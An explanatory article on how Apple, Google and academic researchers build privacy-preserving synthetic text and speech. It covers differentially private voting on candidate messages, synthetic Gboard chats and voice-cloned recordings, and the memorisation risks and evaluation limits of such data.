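1. A language model writes a large set of messages on many topics, without access to anyone's email. One example is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
2. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as its language, topic and length.
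3. It sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
4. Each device calculates embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the closest synthetic one. If embeddings had only two numbers, an email at (0.8, 0.3) would be closer to a tennis message at (0.9, 0.2) than to a parcel notice at (0.1, 0.7).
5. The device sends a noisy vote, but none of the email.
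6. Apple adds up the votes and uses the winning messages to train or test its models, or varies them for another round.

Suppose Apple sends four candidates to 10,000 phones. Each phone sends its true choice half the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It therefore sends its true choice with probability 5/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8. The ratio is 5, so the privacy budget is ln 5, or about 1.6. If n phones really prefer a message, Apple can expect this many votes for it:

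n × 5/8 + (10,000 − n) × 1/8 = 1,250 + n/2

The estimate of n is therefore 2 × (votes − 1,250). One round might go like this:

| Candidate | Phones that prefer it | Votes Apple receives | Apple's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your parcel will arrive on Thursday | 4,500 | 3,472 | 4,444 |
| Please find the minutes attached | 2,980 | 2,755 | 3,010 |
| Would you like to play tennis tomorrow? | 2,500 | 2,531 | 2,562 |
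| The llama has escaped again | 20 | 1,242 | −16 |

The noise barely affects the three popular messages. The estimate for the llama message has a standard error of about 66, so Apple can't distinguish its 20 supporters from none. Apple would drop that message and ask the model for variations on the others, such as a message about soccer instead of tennis.

A phone always votes for the closest candidate, even when none is very close. If thousands of people receive school newsletters and no candidate resembles one, their phones vote for something else. Apple published neither the privacy budget for these votes nor a figure for how much they improved its email summaries.

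### Repeating the vote

Apple's method resembles Private Evolution, which Microsoft researchers and others first developed for images. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) starts from the observation that a large public model can produce examples close to the private ones but rarely does so by chance, so the method uses repeated votes to steer the model towards them.

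*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to text. In its example, two private restaurant reviews both vote for the invented review "A great spot for pizza", and another candidate gets no votes. The server adds noise to each count and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. It then has a language model rephrase the winners or fill in blanked-out words. Both the winners and their variations go into the next round, so a good candidate isn't lost if its variations are worse.

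Each private text has one vote per round, so removing it changes one count by 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 votes, the zCDP formula gives a privacy budget of 1 / (2 × 10²) = 0.005 per round. Ten rounds use 0.05, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.7 at a δ of one in a million. This much noise could eliminate a candidate with three votes but is very unlikely to eliminate one with hundreds.

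Xie and colleagues tested their method on business reviews, reviews of research papers and medical abstracts. With the same GPT-2 models and privacy budgets of 1 to 4, its synthetic text was about as useful as text from a privately trained generator, and sometimes more useful. *PrE-Text* (2024) applied the idea to text stored across many devices. Small models trained on its synthetic text predicted the next word at least as well as models trained privately on the devices, with about a hundredth of the communication per round.

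Repeated voting is awkward to run on real phones. Bao, Chang and colleagues point out in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) that Xie and colleagues' method would send thousands of candidates to every participant in each round, and that tens of rounds could take hours. Google Research adds that such methods depend heavily on hand-written prompts for the first candidates and make poor use of the private information when choosing among them.

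Bao and colleagues replace the rounds of voting with two short exchanges. Each phone first reports, in disguised form, which group of similar texts its text belongs to. Two servers run by separate parties then average the embeddings in each large enough group, adding noise, and a model turns each average back into text. In tests on four data sets, this method did about as well as the best method that requires a trusted server.

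### Invented conversations for Gboard

Google has tested text from public sources on real keyboard users. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, used a language model to filter 360 million web texts by whether people were likely to discuss the topic on their phones, keeping about 17 percent of the material. The model also turned some articles into chats and generated other chats from scratch. For the chats generated from scratch, the prompt gave the writer's age and sex, the app, the time and day, the recipient and the topic.

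Wu and colleagues trained small keyboard models on these texts and sent them to phones. Each phone measured how often a model correctly predicted the next word the phone's owner had typed. The table shows the share of correct predictions before any training on user data.

| Training text | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted web pages | 11.82% | 4.41% |
| Sorted web pages | 14.25% | 4.91% |
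| Artificial chats | 13.08% | 4.01% |
| Sorted pages and artificial chats | 14.52% | 5.25% |

In the United States, combining artificial chats with sorted web pages beat ordinary web pages by 2.70 points, but sorted pages alone accounted for 2.43 of those points. Most of the benefit came from a model choosing suitable text that people had already written. In India, artificial chats alone did worse than unsorted web pages, perhaps because the prompts did not mention the country.

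Private training on real typing then raised the American model's accuracy to at least 17 percent. Starting from the improved synthetic text cut the private training needed to reach that level from 1,100 rounds to about 600. In a live test after private training, Americans using the new model typed 0.11 percent faster than those using a model that had started from ordinary web pages, and the share of words they changed was 0.64 percent lower. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) says that training on user data is "still critical" before Google launches these small models.

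### Speech from a synthetic voice

Synthetic speech is further from replacing real data. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) used recordings of children aged 7 to 12 telling stories from pictures. They cloned 80 of the children's voices, each from a single clip of about four seconds, and produced 16,000 artificial recordings. They then fine-tuned copies of a small Whisper recogniser and tested them on real recordings of other children.

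Without extra training, the recogniser had a word error rate of 19.8 percent. Training on synthetic speech reduced it to 16.4 percent and training on real speech to 8.8 percent, so synthetic speech gave about 30 percent of the improvement that real speech did. Training on both gave 9.2 percent, no better than real speech alone. The words mattered more than the voices. With voices from another group of children reading the same stories, the error rate was 17.7 percent, but with the original voices reading transcripts of science lessons, it was 24.5 percent, worse than with no extra training.

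The results are similar for adults. *On the Problem of Text-To-Speech Model Selection for Synthetic Data Generation* (2024) reports that training on synthetic speech alone gave less than twice the error rate of training on real speech. One earlier study found about twice the error rate, and another found more than three times.

Mixing real and synthetic speech works better than replacing one with the other. In *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026) had synthetic voices read the words from 54 hours of recorded calls to banks. They also made a version with the echo of real rooms. The table shows word error rates on real calls.

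| Training speech | Clean synthetic speech | Synthetic speech with echo |
|---|---|---|
| No bank calls | 10.90% | 10.90% |
| All real | 8.68% | 8.68% |
| 70% real, 30% synthetic | 8.66% | 8.45% |
| 50% real, 50% synthetic | 10.08% | 9.31% |
| 10% real, 90% synthetic | 11.00% | 10.26% |
| All real, plus as much synthetic | 8.74% | 8.01% |

A company could apparently replace about 30 percent of its recordings with synthetic speech without loss, although the differences were a few tenths and came from single training runs. With a further change to the recogniser, Labrak and colleagues matched the result from training on all the real speech by using a quarter of it and the full synthetic set. But the synthetic voices read transcripts of real calls, so the company would still need its customers' words.

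### Generated search queries

Search engines train their ranking on pairs of queries and pages. The pages are often public, so a company may only need to replace the queries. *Synthetic Query Generation for Privacy-Preserving Deep Retrieval Systems* (Carranza, Kurakin and colleagues, 2023) tested this with about 533,000 such pairs from Bing. The researchers trained a language model, with and without differential privacy, to write a query for each page, and then trained a search system on the invented queries. The table shows how often the right page was among the top ten results for a real query.

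| Privacy budget (epsilon) | Invented queries | Real queries, with privacy noise in the search training |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 41.9% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 33.4% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 32.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 31.1% | 3.9% |

Without a privacy guarantee, invented queries worked as well as real ones for training the search system. With a privacy budget of 3, the system trained on invented queries found about a quarter fewer of the right pages than one trained on real queries without protection. The low figures in the last column partly reflect the training method, which compares each query with many pages at once and so needs a lot of noise. Carranza and colleagues did not try specialised ways to reduce that noise.

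The loss is visible in the generated queries. For a page about a Mickey Mouse programme, the real query was about the show's characters, but the generator with a budget of 3 wrote "what is in this code for dfr1".

### Is it private because no person wrote it?

A generator trained on user data can memorise it like any other model. Carranza and colleagues tested this by adding made-up pairs of queries and pages to the training data, with a random ten-digit number in each page. Without differential privacy, they extracted 67 percent of the numbers planted ten times and all of those planted a hundred times. With a privacy budget of 16, they extracted none. A budget that large gives a weak theoretical guarantee, so the result shows only that this attack failed.

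*The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that an attacker can use synthetic text alone, without access to the generator, to learn which examples were in the training data. Strange sequences leave fewer traces in the output than more ordinary ones, because the generator seldom writes anything like them. A company that tests for leaks by planting only gibberish in the training data could therefore underestimate the risk to normal sentences.

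The formal guarantee also covers only the private training step. If the public model had already been trained on the same queries from the web, noise added later could not remove their influence. Carranza and colleagues checked samples and found fewer than 1.9 percent of the Bing queries word for word in their model's public training text.

Artificial speech can have an identifiable voice even if the sentence is invented. For example, a parent might recognise a clone of their child's voice. Labrak and colleagues avoided cloning by describing each voice in words. This is safer, but their method still required real transcripts.

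How well voting protects privacy depends on how the company chooses the candidate messages. It could write "Your biopsy with Doctor Okafor is on Thursday" and see which phones select it. In the example with four messages, the noise limits how much the company can learn from one vote. A phone's vote can raise the odds that its user has a similar message at most fivefold, but repeated votes can raise them further.

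Bao and colleagues raise a different concern, that differential privacy doesn't stop a model from writing something close to one person's unusual email. If the guarantee holds, the model would have been almost as likely to write it had that email not been in the data. The match is then closer to coincidence than to a leak, but it may still bother the person who wrote the email. Their method makes such matches unlikely by discarding small groups before writing anything.

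### What invented data leaves out

A language model can't use a name that became famous after its training ended, so Google looks for new words on users' phones, as *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes. Artificial text can also lack established words. The chats that Wu and colleagues' model invented from scratch contained only 79.3 percent of the 30,000 words in Gboard's American vocabulary.

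Synthetic speech is also too clean. Software that rates how natural speech sounds gave Labrak and colleagues' synthetic voices 4.36 and the real bank calls 2.08. Adding echo reduced the synthetic score to 1.34 but made the speech more useful for training, so a recording that sounds pleasant may be a poor example of a real call.

Mistakes are harder to invent than noise. Goodarzi and colleagues removed "um" and "uh" from their texts so that the synthetic voice would not read them out like a script, but real children often hesitate. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how errors were generated for Gboard's proofreading tool. The researchers asked Google's Gemini model to imagine itself as a school teacher and add errors its students might make, then used simple rules to swap, drop or repeat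 letters. About half of the grammar errors involved verbs, but that proportion came from the model, not from Gboard users. The researchers also discarded about 40 percent of the examples because Gemini could not restore the original sentence, and this probably removed many of the most confusing mistakes.

Voting helps with common requests but not with rare ones. The llama message lost because few people needed it, and a larger privacy budget would not have changed that. A company that wants examples of unusual requests has to write them deliberately or ask for them from people who make such requests.

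### Why a real sample is still necessary

A company that tests a service only on synthetic data can greatly overestimate how well it works. Goodarzi and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on synthetic speech. It got 2.1 percent of words wrong on similar synthetic speech and 16.4 percent wrong on real children's speech.

Tests made from artificial data can also favour the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues compared a proofreading model trained on their new synthetic data with one trained on Google's older data, which was web text with added typing errors. On the new synthetic test, the new model gave acceptable corrections 87.5 percent of the time and the old one 71.4 percent. On the older test, the old model was slightly ahead, by 68.7 to 66.6 percent. Neither test contained text that Gboard users had typed.

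Zhang and colleagues resolved this by giving more weight to synthetic examples that predicted the results of live tests of ten earlier models. A small model trained privately on users' phones helped identify realistic sentences. The final model combined old and new data, and users accepted or clicked on its corrections more often, with gains of 2.47 to 7.18 percent on the main measures.

In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made artificial copies of 507 Turkish recordings and measured how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a speech recogniser's error rate equally well. Copies made with a stock voice from one speech generator were worth about 9 real recordings. The best copies were worth 122 when the researchers used six recognisers and 70 when they used nineteen. The estimate of 122 is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 49 to 239.

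The best copies cloned each speaker's voice and added the background noise of the original recording, so making them required the real recordings they were supposed to replace. Buying real speech may be easier. At six seconds each, 122 recordings would contain about twelve minutes of speech and cost about $46 at the Speech Accessibility Project's highest rate, before recruitment and transcription. Synthetic tests are more useful for comparing recognisers, which ranked in nearly the same order on most of the copies as on real speech.

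In a 2026 prompt, Apple asks people to share real audio and text to improve its foundation models. Apple has not said that its synthetic data fell short, and the request is not evidence that it did. But Apple could use recordings from people who agree to find where its synthetic examples differ from real requests, which it cannot fully learn from votes on those examples.
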